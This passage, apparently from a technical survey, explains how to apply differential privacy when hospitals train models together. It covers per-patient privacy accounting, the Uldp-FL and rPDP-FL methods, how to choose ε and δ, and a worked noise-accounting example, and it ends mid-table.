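A hospital that trains a model on chest scans will usually count each scan as one record, because the training software handles one scan at a time. Suppose the hospital guarantees ε = 0.5 per record, and one patient has 20 scans. Someone who wants to know whether that patient has lung cancer can look for traces of all 20 scans in the model. By group privacy, the guarantee for the patient is therefore weaker, at ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10.

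δ grows even faster. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uldp-FL*, use a standard group-privacy formula, which for $k = 20$ scans at ε = 0.5 multiplies δ by about 267,000. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, give a tighter factor, $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, which comes to about 34,000. The table uses the tighter one, with ε = 0.5 per scan.

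| Scans per patient | ε for the patient | δ grows by a factor of | Largest possible certainty, starting from 50% (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 17 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 34,000 | 99.995% |

A δ of one in a million per scan becomes about 0.034 for a patient with 20 scans, which is far too large for any hospital.

If δ is held fixed, ε grows faster than the size of the group. Kato and colleagues calculated this for a typical training run of 100,000 steps with δ = 0.00001. One record had ε = 2.85, but a group of 32 records had ε = 2,100, where simple multiplication would give 91. Much of the excess comes from the general conversion formula, which does not use the fact that the noise is Gaussian. A rough direct calculation for the same run gives about 300, which is still too high to give a patient any real protection.

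ISRL-DP protects each record as the hospital defines it, so a hospital that wants to protect patients has to account for those who have several records.

### Protecting the whole patient inside one hospital

The hospital can merge everything it holds on a patient into one record. A table of heart failure patients might have one row per patient, with the latest blood pressure, the number of past admissions and the outcome. Ordinary record-level differentially private training then protects all of the patient's data with no further accounting. However, merging loses detail. Twenty scans with 20 separate diagnoses fit into one training example only if the model can take a series of scans, and keeping only the latest scan discards the other 19.

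The hospital can cap the number of records it keeps per patient at $k$ and apply group privacy to those records. With a cap of two scans, ε = 0.5 per scan becomes ε = 1 per patient. Kato and colleagues point out that a high cap requires a lot of noise, while a low cap discards data and may bias the model. The patients with the most scans are often the sickest, so a low cap removes data on the cases doctors may care about most.

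The hospital should set the cap from general knowledge rather than from its own data, because a cap equal to the largest number of scans any patient has would reveal something about that patient. Which scans it keeps for a patient should also depend only on that patient's records. Otherwise, a change to one patient's data could alter which scans the hospital keeps for others.

**Clipping per patient.** Clipping scales a gradient down when its length exceeds a fixed bound $C$. Training software normally clips each record's gradient, but the hospital can instead add up the gradients from all of a patient's scans and clip the total. Removing that patient then changes the hospital's sum by at most $C$, however many scans they have, and replacing all of their data changes it by at most $2C$. This method needs neither a cap nor group privacy. However, a patient with 20 scans has no more influence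 than a patient with one, and the hospital may have to modify its software.

All three methods depend on the hospital recognizing which records belong to the same person. If it has registered someone twice under different spellings, that person counts as two patients, and the limit on their privacy loss doubles from ε to 2ε.

The table compares the noise each method adds to the average gradient for two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. It assumes that noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ is enough to hide a change of length $C$.

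| What the hospital does | All patients have 20 scans | 999 patients have two scans, one has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects single scans only | $\sigma C/20{,}000$ | $\sigma C/2{,}018$ |
| Protects any 20 scans together | $\sigma C/1{,}000$ | $\sigma C/101$ |
| Caps at two scans and protects both | $\sigma C/1{,}000$ | $\sigma C/1{,}000$ |
| Clips each patient's total | $\sigma C/1{,}000$ | $\sigma C/1{,}000$ |

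In the first hospital, every way of protecting patients needs 20 times the noise of protecting scans, because the hospital has only 1,000 patients, however many scans it holds. In the second, protecting any 20 scans is wasteful because a single patient increases the noise tenfold for everyone. Capping each patient at two scans works as well as clipping there and discards only 18 scans. The same cap would discard 18,000 scans in the first hospital, so clipping is the better choice there.

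### Patients treated at several hospitals

None of these methods accounts for a patient's records at another hospital. If Alice is a patient at hospitals A and B, and each guarantees ε = 1 for all the data it holds on her, the losses add and her overall guarantee is only ε = 2. This also holds when the hospitals train together, because neither hospital's factor cancels in the ratio of transcript probabilities.

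Liu and Li prove that the δs add up in the same way when institutions publish separately. They also construct a case with Laplace noise where the loss exactly equals the sum of the ε values, so no smaller bound can hold in general. If the guarantees are per scan, a patient's ε also grows with the number of scans. With 20 scans at A and four at B, all at ε = 0.5, Alice's total ε is 12.

Neither hospital can work this out alone. Hospital A doesn't know whether Alice also goes to B, and asking would tell B that she is a patient at A. Examining its own output wouldn't help either, as an example from Liu and Li shows. Two hospitals each hold one bit about a patient, and the secret is whether the bits differ. Each hospital publishes its bit by randomized response, reporting the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite value otherwise. Each bit on its own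 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so either report alone reveals nothing about the secret. But at ε = 1, anyone who compares the two reports can guess the secret correctly about 61% of the time.

Researchers often exclude this situation by assumption. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the silo-specific definition discussed earlier, assume that each person has at most one record in the whole network, and give the example of students who each attend one school. The assumption is much less realistic for hospitals, since patients move and see specialists elsewhere.

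### Limiting a person's total contribution across hospitals

Uldp-FL, the method that Kato and colleagues developed, extends per-patient clipping to a whole network. With $N$ hospitals, each round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each hospital $s$ trains a separate copy of it for each patient $u$, using only that patient's records, and computes the change in the parameters.
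3. The hospital clips this change to length $C$ and multiplies it by a weight $w_{s,u}$. Each patient's weights add up to 1 across all hospitals.
4. The hospital adds up the results for all its patients, adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2C^2/N$ to each parameter, and sends the total.
5. The server adds up the hospitals' messages and updates the model.

Alice's total contribution to a round is then at most

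$$\sum_{s=1}^{N} w_{s,\text{Alice}}\, C = C ,$$

however many hospitals she attends. The noise from all the hospitals together has variance $\sigma^2C^2$, as if one institution had clipped all her data and added the noise itself.

The simplest choice is to give every hospital the weight $1/N$. Alternatively, the weights can be proportional to the number of records each hospital has on the patient, so a hospital with most of Alice's scans gets most of her weight. The hospitals must then combine their counts without revealing them to each other or to the server, and Kato and colleagues designed an encrypted protocol for this.

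They assume that the hospitals have already linked their records and share an identifier for each patient. This is a demanding assumption because linking patients across institutions is itself a privacy problem. But the algorithm needs linked records only if its weights depend on record counts or the server picks a random sample of patients for each round. With equal weights, a hospital only has to recognize its own patients and limit each one's contribution to $C/N$.

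Kato and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol, that nobody colludes, and that secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the messages. With equal weights, the assumption about secure aggregation is unnecessary too. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the squared ratio of a patient's contribution to the noise, and these squared ratios add up over messages. In one hospital's message, the contribution is at most $C/N$ and the noise is $\sigma C/\sqrt{N}$, so the squared ratio is at most $1/(N\sigma^2)$. Over $N$ messages, the total is at most $1/\sigma^2$, the same as for the sum alone.

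However, if Alice's whole weight falls on one hospital, the square for that hospital's message is $N/\sigma^2$. In a network of five hospitals, the noise is then too small by a factor of about 2.2 against anyone who sees this message separately. A network that doesn't trust its server should therefore use equal weights or add more noise.

Kato and colleagues tested Uldp-FL on credit card fraud, handwritten digits, heart disease data from four hospitals and breast cancer data from six institutions. They had no real data on people with records in several places, so they assigned the records to simulated people at random. They compared Uldp-FL with two simpler methods. Adding enough noise to hide each institution's entire update gave poor accuracy. Capping the records per person and using group privacy gave reasonable accuracy but usually a very large ε. Uldp-FL reached competitive accuracy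 at a much smaller ε, though it still did worse than training without privacy. Weights based on record counts made it learn faster, especially when there were many institutions and each person's records were unevenly spread among them.

Capping did well in one setting, where a cap of two gave a fairly small ε with 10,000 simulated people and about six digits each. Kato and colleagues suggest that capping may be better when everyone has only one or two records and the dataset is large. Uldp-FL had trouble with only 100 people who each had at most two kinds of digit, probably because a copy of the model trained on one person's data fits that data too closely.

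The encrypted protocol is practical only for small models because its running time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The two medical models had fewer than 100 parameters each. Hospitals that want to train a large image model would have to use equal weights for now.

### When separate releases identify someone

Adding up the ε values gives an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't show how many releases a real attack would need. Liu and Li answer this question for a simple model. Each of $k$ institutions holds one yes-or-no fact about each of $n$ people, and each fact is as random as a coin flip. Every institution uses randomized response to publish its fact about the same unknown person. The attacker knows the true facts about everyone and picks the person who best matches the $k$ noisy reports.

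Picking one person out of $n$ takes $\ln n$ units of information, and each report supplies about $\varepsilon^2/8$ units when ε is small. This suggests a threshold of

$$k^* \approx \frac{8\ln n}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

Liu and Li prove that any attacker is likely to fail when $k$ is far below the threshold, and that the matching attack almost always succeeds once $k$ is somewhat more than twice the threshold. In their simulations, the attacker was right half the time when $k$ was about 1.5 times the threshold, which is about 84 institutions for 500 people and ε = 1.

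Most hospital networks have fewer than 84 members, but they aren't necessarily safe, because that threshold is for singling out one person among all $n$. An attacker who has already narrowed the search to two people needs far fewer reports, and one who can't fully identify someone may still learn a lot.

The proof also assumes that each person has at most one record per institution, that everyone is equally likely to be the target, and that each institution publishes without seeing what the others have sent. These assumptions don't fit federated training well. Hospitals that train together respond to each other's messages in every round, and each update combines data from many patients rather than describing one. Liu and Li's proof that the attack works covers only randomized response. For Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001, they calculate a threshold about 24 times higher, but they have not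 tested this on real training.

The more useful part of the result is that halving ε quadruples the number of releases an attacker needs. Liu and Li also conclude that if enough institutions publish using randomized response, they can't prevent identification by acting independently. The institutions would have to coordinate, for example by counting how many have already released something about a person and adding more noise as the count rises. Liu and Li only sketch such a scheme.

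### Choosing ε and δ

NIST's guidelines are meant to help organizations judge privacy promises, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. In them, Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes in implementing the mathematics in software.

For a hospital network, ε alone isn't enough to judge a privacy claim. A usable statement would be "ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ for replacing all of one patient's data at this hospital, covering every message sent during training." Leaving out "all of one patient's data" could hide a factor of 20 in ε. The statement should also specify "replacing", because many papers instead compare datasets with and without a record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so ε = 1 for adding or removing a record guarantees only ε = 2 for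 replacing it.

A hospital can choose ε by working backward from the harm it wants to prevent, though no formula gives the right value. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% suspicion that a patient has a certain disease, and the hospital wants to keep that suspicion below 5% whatever the attacker knows about other patients. The odds may then grow by a factor of at most 5.2, so ε = ln 5.2, or about 1.65. This total has to cover everything the hospital will release about the patient. If the hospital retrains the model every year for five years and the yearly privacy losses are simply added, each year can use ε = 0.33. The model may be useless at that level, in which case the hospital has to decide whether the benefit of a better model justifies a weaker guarantee.

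δ is easier to choose. It should be far below $1/n$, because the definition allows an algorithm that exposes $n\delta$ records on average. For a network with 100,000 patients, δ = 10⁻⁷ keeps that to a hundredth of a patient. If the guarantee is per scan, δ has to be smaller still, because it grows when the hospital converts it into a guarantee for the patient.

There is also little reason to accept a large δ, because reducing it adds little noise. In a common formula for Gaussian noise, the standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ increases the noise by only 26%, while halving ε doubles it.

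Published experiments don't always follow this advice. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, cite the rule of thumb that δ should shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of the number of records, $n$. But they used δ = 0.001, about half of $1/n$, for 486 heart disease records. For a language dataset with about half a million examples, they used δ = 0.0001, which would allow about 50 exposed records.

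### Budgets that differ between hospitals and patients

When hospitals in one network choose different privacy budgets, training with a lenient hospital doesn't weaken the protection of a strict hospital's records, because that protection depends only on the noise the strict hospital adds. But the privacy losses add up for a patient with records at both. If ε is 0.5 at one hospital and 4 at the other, the patient's total is 4.5, so the stricter budget does little to protect them.

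Privacy budgets can also differ between patients at the same hospital. Some patients may accept a weak guarantee to get a better model, while others want a strong guarantee. Without personal budgets, the hospital has to either give everyone the strictest guarantee any patient asks for or leave out the patients with the strictest requirements.

rPDP-FL, proposed by Liu, Lou and colleagues, adds the same noise for every record but samples some records less often. In each round, the server picks each hospital with the same probability λ. Each chosen hospital then takes several training steps, and at every step it includes each record with a probability $q$ that depends on the record's privacy budget ε. A record with a smaller ε has a smaller $q$, so it influences fewer steps and loses less privacy.

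To find the right $q$, the server calculates the total ε for a range of sampling probabilities and fits a curve of the form

$$\varepsilon \approx e^{aq+b}+c .$$

The hospitals then use the curve to find each record's $q$ from its privacy budget. The fit had an $R^2$ above 99%. The server needs no patient data for this step. During training, each hospital tracks the privacy loss of its records and stops using those that have run out of budget.

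Sampling hospitals adds protection only against those who don't know which hospitals took part, so it adds none against the server. It also adds none if every hospital joins every round, as in the heart disease experiment.

In the main experiments, 70% of records had ε = 0.1, 20% had ε = 1 and 10% had ε = 5, with looser budgets for one large image model. rPDP-FL was more accurate than either giving every record the strictest budget or dropping records whose budgets were below the average. This held for heart disease data from four hospitals and for image and language data split among ten simulated institutions. The advantage over dropping records suggests that even those with very small budgets help improve accuracy.

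Liu, Lou and colleagues also tested their sampling method on pooled data, without federated training. It reached 81.9% accuracy on heart disease, compared with 77.2% for an earlier method that uses every record equally until its budget runs out. On handwritten digits, it reached 94.8%, compared with 84.1% for the earlier method. The heart disease and language results use the lax δ, so hospitals may not get the same accuracy with a stricter one.

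Personal budgets may work badly when the people who want more privacy are also those whose data the model most needs. In another test on pooled data, heart disease patients had ε = 0.05 and healthy people had ε = 0.5. Personal budgets brought no visible improvement for the patients, possibly because early training used mostly healthy people's records. rPDP-FL also assumes that each person has only one record in the whole network, so it doesn't solve the problem of the patient with 20 scans.

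*Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) addresses that problem by setting budgets for both records and people. When everybody has the same ε, a guarantee for all of a person's data also covers each record, but with personal budgets it may not. Suppose a patient has an overall budget of 1, an HIV test with a budget of 0.1, and 30 blood pressure readings with a budget of 0.5 each. A guarantee of ε = 1 for the patient is too weak for the HIV test, but if every record used its full budget, the patient's total would be 15.1.

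Hybrid-PDP meets both limits by choosing a threshold τ and removing every record whose budget is below it. It treats the remaining records as if each had a budget of exactly τ, and keeps only as many per person as that person's overall budget allows. With τ = 0.2, it removes the HIV test and keeps five of the blood pressure readings. It then runs an ordinary record-level method with ε = τ/4. Choosing τ privately has already used half of the budget, and Hybrid-PDP halves the rest because removing one record can let another take its place, so that the selected data differ in two records.

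Ding and colleagues tested this method on counts, sums and maximums in nine datasets, including bank transactions and salaries. It had the smallest error in 26 of 27 cases. Compared with the best alternative in each case, it reduced the error by a factor of 16.6 on average (median 6.6).

They did not test it on model training, and it works on data that one party has already collected. It also requires δ = 0, which rules out the Gaussian noise that hospitals normally use in training. A hospital could fix τ in advance and use only the record-selection step before training, but it would then have to account for how δ grows over all the records it keeps for each patient.

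## Training with a central server: adding the noise and tracking the loss over rounds

After a hospital has decided what counts as a record and chosen ε and δ, it still has to work out how much noise to add. The standard method is noisy minibatch gradient descent, which adds two steps inside the hospital to the simple training round described at the start. These steps are easy to carry out, but tracking the privacy loss is harder, and a careless choice of calculation can lead to far more noise than necessary. In the example below, two valid calculations for the same guarantee differ 25-fold in the noise they require.

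### One round, line by line

Lowy and Razaviyayn give the algorithm for $N$ hospitals and $R$ rounds. With clipping included, round $r$ starts as in the simple version: each hospital receives the parameters $w_r$, draws $K$ of its $n$ records at random and computes the gradient $g_j$ for each. It then continues like this:

1. The hospital clips each gradient to length $C$ by multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\lVert g_j\rVert)$.
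2. It averages the $K$ clipped gradients.
3. For every coordinate of the average, it draws a fresh random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and adds it.
4. It sends the result, $\tilde g_i$, to the server, which averages the hospitals' messages and updates the model.

In symbols, with $u_i$ for hospital $i$'s noise,

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\Big) + u_i, \qquad w_{r+1} = \Pi\Big[w_r - \eta\,\frac{\tilde g_1 + \dots + \tilde g_N}{N}\Big].$$

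The symbol Π means that if the new parameters fall outside an allowed region, the server moves them to the nearest point inside it. After the last round, the server returns an average of the models from all the rounds, which smooths out some of the noise. The hospitals can also send their noisy messages directly to each other, without a server. Software packages usually call the hospital's part of the round DP-SGD.

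The noise added in step 3 provides the guarantee, and the clipping in step 1 determines how much noise is needed. Nothing the server does with the noisy messages can weaken the guarantee, because it is all post-processing. A dishonest server can't weaken it by sending unusual parameters either, because a clipped gradient is never longer than $C$, whatever the parameters.

Lowy and Razaviyayn assume that every gradient has length at most $L$, so their own version uses $L$ in place of $C$ and does not clip. For logistic regression, a hospital can guarantee such a limit by scaling each patient's measurements $x$, including the constant, to a length of at most 1, because the gradient $(p-y)x$ then also has length at most 1. Nothing similar limits the gradients of a deep network, so the hospital has to clip them.

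The hospital has to clip each record's gradient separately. If it clipped only the average, one record with a very large gradient could change the result by up to $2C$, instead of $2C/K$, and the hospital would need $K$ times as much noise. The $K$ records in a batch must also be different, because a record that appears twice can change the average by twice as much. Lowy and Razaviyayn's accuracy proof allows repeats, but the limit of $2L/K$ in their privacy proof holds only without repeats.

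### Averaging the noise across hospitals

Each hospital draws its noise independently, so the noises partly cancel when the server averages the messages. Variances of independent noises add, and dividing a sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{u_1 + \dots + u_N}{N}\Big) = \frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

in each coordinate. With ten hospitals, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 3.2. The gradients themselves don't cancel in this way if the hospitals have similar patients, so the shared model learns from a clearer signal than any one hospital sends. The guarantee for each hospital's records is unaffected, because it rests on the full noise in that hospital's own message.

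Liu and colleagues saw this effect in data from 23 road sensors that classify passing vehicles. Without noise, models that each sensor trained alone could beat the shared model, but with noise the shared model could do better.

If some hospitals miss some rounds, the variance becomes $\sigma^2/M$, where $1/M$ is the average over rounds of 1 divided by the number of hospitals present. Suppose all ten take part in half the rounds and only two in the other half. Then $M$ is about 3.3, although six hospitals take part on average. A few poorly attended rounds can therefore undo much of the reduction in variance.

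A small hospital can do similar damage if every message has the same weight. When hospitals use all their records in every round, the noise each one needs is proportional to $1/n$. Suppose nine hospitals have 10,000 patients each and a tenth has 500. The tenth adds 20 times as much noise as each of the others, which makes the plain average about twice as noisy as one large hospital's message. If the server weights each message by the number of patients, the average has only about a third of the noise in one large hospital's message. The network should therefore use these weights unless it has a good reason to give the small hospital equal weight.

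### Four tools for the accounting

The **sensitivity** $\Delta$ is the most that replacing one record can change the average gradient before the hospital adds noise. Two gradients of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$, and each record has weight $1/K$ in the average, so $\Delta = 2L/K$. For a full batch of all the hospital's $n$ records, $\Delta = 2L/n$. Software that compares datasets with and without a record typically uses half this value, which gives only half the noise needed for protection under replacement.

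**Amplification by sampling.** If the hospital draws its batch at random and keeps the draw secret, nobody else can be sure that Alice's record had any influence on the message. Suppose a step is (ε, δ)-private for the records in the batch. For the whole dataset, it is then $(\varepsilon', K\delta/n)$-private with

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{K}{n}\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\Big).$$

When a hospital samples a batch of $K = 100$ records from its $n = 10{,}000$, ε = 1 for the batch becomes about 0.017 for the dataset. Sampling reduces ε by a smaller factor when less noise is added to the batch, so at the same sampling rate ε = 8 becomes 3.4.

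**Advanced composition.** If each of $R$ rounds is $(\tilde\varepsilon, \tilde\delta)$-private, all of them together are private with

$$\varepsilon = \tilde\varepsilon\sqrt{2R\ln(1/\delta')} + R\,\tilde\varepsilon\,(e^{\tilde\varepsilon}-1), \qquad \delta = R\tilde\delta + \delta',$$

for any $\delta'$ between 0 and 1 that the hospital picks. The first term, which dominates when $\tilde\varepsilon$ is small enough, is the source of the growth with $\sqrt{R}$.

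**Rényi and zero-concentrated accounting.** Advanced composition needs an ε and a δ for every round, which is a crude description of Gaussian noise. Rényi differential privacy instead limits an average of the probability ratio. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the output under two adjacent datasets, it limits the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\!\left[\Big(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

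for a chosen number α > 1. A larger α gives more weight to the rare outputs that reveal the most. These limits simply add up over rounds, and a total of $D_\alpha$ implies ordinary (ε, δ)-privacy with $\varepsilon = D_\alpha + \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$.

For Gaussian noise the divergence is $\alpha\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, a straight line in α. One number, $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, therefore describes the whole line. An algorithm whose divergence is at most $\rho\alpha$ for every α satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ. The hospital adds up ρ over the rounds and converts once at the end, using the α that gives the smallest result:

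$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Random batches don't produce such a simple line. Liu and colleagues describe the usual workflow for these batches, which is to add up the Rényi divergences for each α in a list, convert each total to an ε, and keep the lowest ε.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has $n = 10{,}000$ patients with one record each. Gradients have length at most $L = 1$, training lasts $R = 100$ rounds, and the hospital wants ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the entire transcript.

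Lowy and Razaviyayn's proof combines the Gaussian mechanism, amplification by sampling and advanced composition. It arrives at

$$\sigma = \frac{16L}{n\varepsilon}\sqrt{R\,\ln\frac{2.5R}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} = \frac{16}{10{,}000}\sqrt{100 \times 19.34 \times 14.51} \approx 0.268 .$$

The batch size doesn't appear in the result. A smaller batch makes each record count for more, but it also makes each record less likely to take part, and the two effects cancel. The formula holds for any batch of at least

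$$K \ge \frac{\varepsilon n}{4\sqrt{2R\ln(2/\delta)}} \approx 46.4 ,$$

so 47 patients are enough.

Now suppose the hospital uses all its records in every round and zero-concentrated accounting. Setting $\rho + 2\sqrt{13.82\,\rho} = 1$ gives a total of ρ = 0.0175. Each round costs $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ with $\Delta = 2/10{,}000 = 0.0002$, so

$$\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{R}{2\rho}} = 0.0002\sqrt{\frac{100}{0.0349}} \approx 0.0107 .$$

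Both calculations correctly prove the same guarantee, but advanced composition requires 25 times as much noise as zero-concentrated accounting. Most of the gap arises because advanced composition with Gaussian noise needs an ε for each round, and that ε must allow for a very unlucky draw of noise. The proof therefore sets $\tilde\varepsilon$ at about 6.2 times Δ/σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the probability ratio, and then adds up the rounds as though each could lose that much. Zero-concentrated accounting adds up the Gaussian losses and allows for an unlucky draw only once, in the final conversion.

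The remaining factor of about 4 comes from two simplifications that each double the noise. The proof uses $2K/n$ for the effect of sampling, where $K/n$ would be nearly enough, and it allows each round only half of what advanced composition permits. In this example it sets $\tilde\varepsilon$ at 0.0093, which the advanced composition formula converts to a total of about 0.51, half the intended budget. Simple addition would have allowed 0.01 per round, so at 100 rounds the proof's version of advanced composition allows slightly less per round than simple addition.

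None of this is a mistake, since Lowy and Razaviyayn wanted to show how error grows with the number of patients and parameters, and constant factors don't affect that. They also mention a tighter accounting method as an alternative. But a hospital that copied the formula and used full batches would get an ε of about 0.04 and lose accuracy as a result.

Better conversions reduce the noise a little further. The conversion that Liu and colleagues use gives about 0.009, and an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 0.0085. Most of the reduction comes from replacing advanced composition.

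The hospital can judge the noise by comparing its length with that of the gradient. With $d$ parameters, noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a model with 100 parameters:

| | Advanced composition | Zero-concentrated accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each coordinate, one hospital | 0.268 | 0.0107 |
| Length of the noise, one hospital | 2.7 | 0.11 |
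| Length of the noise, average over ten hospitals | 0.85 | 0.034 |
| Longest possible gradient | 1 | 1 |

The average gradient is usually much shorter than 1, because different patients' gradients partly cancel, and it shrinks as the model improves. If its length is 0.1 late in training, noise of length 0.034 still leaves its direction fairly clear, while noise of length 0.85 hides it almost completely. The choice of accounting method alone can therefore determine whether ten hospitals get a usable model.

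The noise is a bigger problem for larger models. With a million parameters, even the smaller noise has a length of 10.7 at one hospital and 3.4 after averaging over ten. This is one reason people often take a large network already trained on public data and use the hospitals' records only to train its last layer.

### Choosing the clipping bound, the batch size and the number of rounds

Lowering the clipping bound $C$ reduces the noise, which is proportional to $C$, but clipping distorts the average when some gradients are much longer than others. Suppose that for one parameter, nine patients have a gradient of −1 and a tenth has +9. The true average is zero, so the parameter should not change. With $C = 1$ the average becomes −0.8, and the update lowers the loss for the nine patients while raising it for the tenth. Long gradients tend to belong to patients whom the model predicts badly,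 who may well be those with unusual conditions.

Lowering $C$ below nearly all the gradient lengths doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together, as a smaller step would. A bound near the typical gradient length is a reasonable start, and the hospital can estimate that length on public data. *DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Andrew and colleagues that adjusts the bound during training to follow a chosen quantile of the update lengths. Hospitals that try this must also add noise to the quantile, since it comes from patients' records.

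The batch size mostly affects computing time. Above the minimum batch size, the privacy noise in Lowy and Razaviyayn's formula doesn't depend on it, but a small batch adds random error of its own because it represents the hospital's patients imperfectly. With gradients of length at most 1, the average over $K$ random patients typically differs from the average over all patients by up to $1/\sqrt{K}$. This is 0.1 for $K = 100$, about as much as the privacy noise of 0.11 in the example, and 0.03 for $K = 1{,}000$. For a small model on tabular data, the hospital can use all its records in every round, which also makes the accounting easier and removes the need to keep the batches secret.

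For a fixed ε, the noise σ needed in each round grows with $\sqrt{R}$, so going from 100 rounds to 400 doubles it. Liu and colleagues point out that the noise also accumulates in the model as a random walk. If the step size η stays the same, four times as many rounds lead to four times as much accumulated noise, because σ doubles and the longer walk adds another factor of 2.

If the hospital divides the step size by four as well, the accumulated noise stays the same, and so does the distance the model can travel. Extra rounds with smaller steps therefore don't have to hurt accuracy, but they take more time and communication. With too few rounds, the model has to take large steps, which can overshoot. A network should therefore use the fewest rounds that keep training stable.

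Theory is a poor guide to how many rounds to run in practice. When all hospitals take part, Lowy and Razaviyayn's choice of $R$ for convex losses includes the term $\min(nN,\ \varepsilon^2n^2N/d)$, which comes to 100,000 rounds for ten hospitals like the one in the example. This choice of $R$ gives the best provable error, but hospitals are unlikely to exchange that many messages.

### What spends the budget

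A hospital uses privacy budget whenever something computed from its records affects what it sends, but not merely by taking part in training. Liu and colleagues note that a hospital's privacy loss is the same whether it trains alone with noisy gradients or shares those same gradients.

| What the hospital does | Does it spend budget? |
|---|---|
| Sends a noisy gradient | yes, every round |
| Takes several local training steps before reporting | yes, for every step |
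| Sends the averages from its normalization layers | yes |
| Reports how well the model does on its validation patients | yes |
| Reports which of several models fits its patients best | yes |
| Repeats the training with other settings and picks the best | yes |
| Receives a model from the server | no |
| Lets others average, process or publish the messages it has sent | no |
| Tests the model in-house and neither reports nor acts on the result | no |

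In the last row, if the hospital stops training because its private test went badly, stopping can reveal information about patient records, because the decision depended on those records and the others can see that it stopped.

Batch normalization is a problem even if the hospital never sends the averages. It rescales each scan using the other scans in the batch, so one patient's scan affects the gradients of all the others. Clipping each gradient then no longer limits that patient's total influence to $2C/K$. The hospital can avoid this by using layers that normalize each scan on its own, or by normalizing with fixed values from public data.

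Validation scores can be reported with little noise by comparison. Suppose the hospital keeps 2,000 patients out of training and reports the model's accuracy on them ten times. One patient can change the accuracy by at most 0.0005. Keeping these patients' total privacy loss at ρ = 0.0175, as in the example, requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.85 percentage points in each report. The reports add no privacy loss for the training patients, because each person's record is used for either training or validation, not both.

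In cluster selection, the server offers several models and each hospital picks the one that suits its patients best. A hospital can make this choice privately with the exponential mechanism, which picks a model at random but favors those with high scores:

$$\Pr[\text{model } g] \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_c\, s(g)}{2\Delta_s}\Big),$$

where $s(g)$ is the model's score, for instance its accuracy, $\Delta_s$ is the most that one record can change a score, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the budget for one choice. Each choice adds $\varepsilon_c^2/8$ to the total ρ. With $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$, making a choice in all 100 rounds costs 0.125, seven times the entire budget in the example. Even ten choices would use up 72% of it.

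Large hospitals can use a smaller $\varepsilon_c$. With 10,000 patients and $\varepsilon_c = 0.01$, a hundred choices use only 7% of the budget, but the comparison of accuracies then has noise of roughly two percentage points. In experiments with smaller datasets, Liu and colleagues found that choosing in every round could be prohibitive, so they also tried choosing in only the first tenth of the rounds.

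### Learning more from each round

The loss is much steeper in some parameter directions than in others. Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly in the rest. Second-order methods adjust for this by estimating the curvature of the loss. In federated training, they usually require the hospitals to compute and send a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This uses up privacy budget and becomes impractical for large models.

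DP-FedSOFIM, the method that Nair and colleagues propose, leaves the hospitals' part of the round unchanged. The server estimates the curvature from the noisy averages it already has, so the estimate is post-processing and costs no privacy. If $G_t$ is the average message in round $t$, the server first updates a running average of all the messages so far,

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t ,$$

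which smooths out noise. With β = 0.9, the variance of the noise in $M_t$ is about 19 times smaller than in $G_t$. The server then replaces $G_t$ in the update by

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(G_t - \frac{M_t\,(M_t^{\top} G_t)}{c + \lVert M_t\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This shrinks the part of $G_t$ that points along $M_t$ by a factor of $c/(c + \lVert M_t\rVert^2)$ relative to the rest. The model therefore moves more cautiously in the direction that has dominated recent rounds, and the server can take larger steps in the others. The extra work is only a few operations per parameter.

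Nair and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which contains everyday photographs, and PathMNIST, which contains images of colorectal cancer tissue in nine classes. They split each dataset unevenly among 20 simulated clients and trained only the last layer of a network already trained on other photographs. All methods ran for 70 rounds with δ = 10⁻⁵.

The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 95% of plain gradient descent's final accuracy, using the smaller of the two networks tested. Accuracy was checked every ten rounds.

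| Images | ε | Rounds needed: plain | Rounds needed: DP-FedSOFIM | Final accuracy: plain | Final accuracy: DP-FedSOFIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
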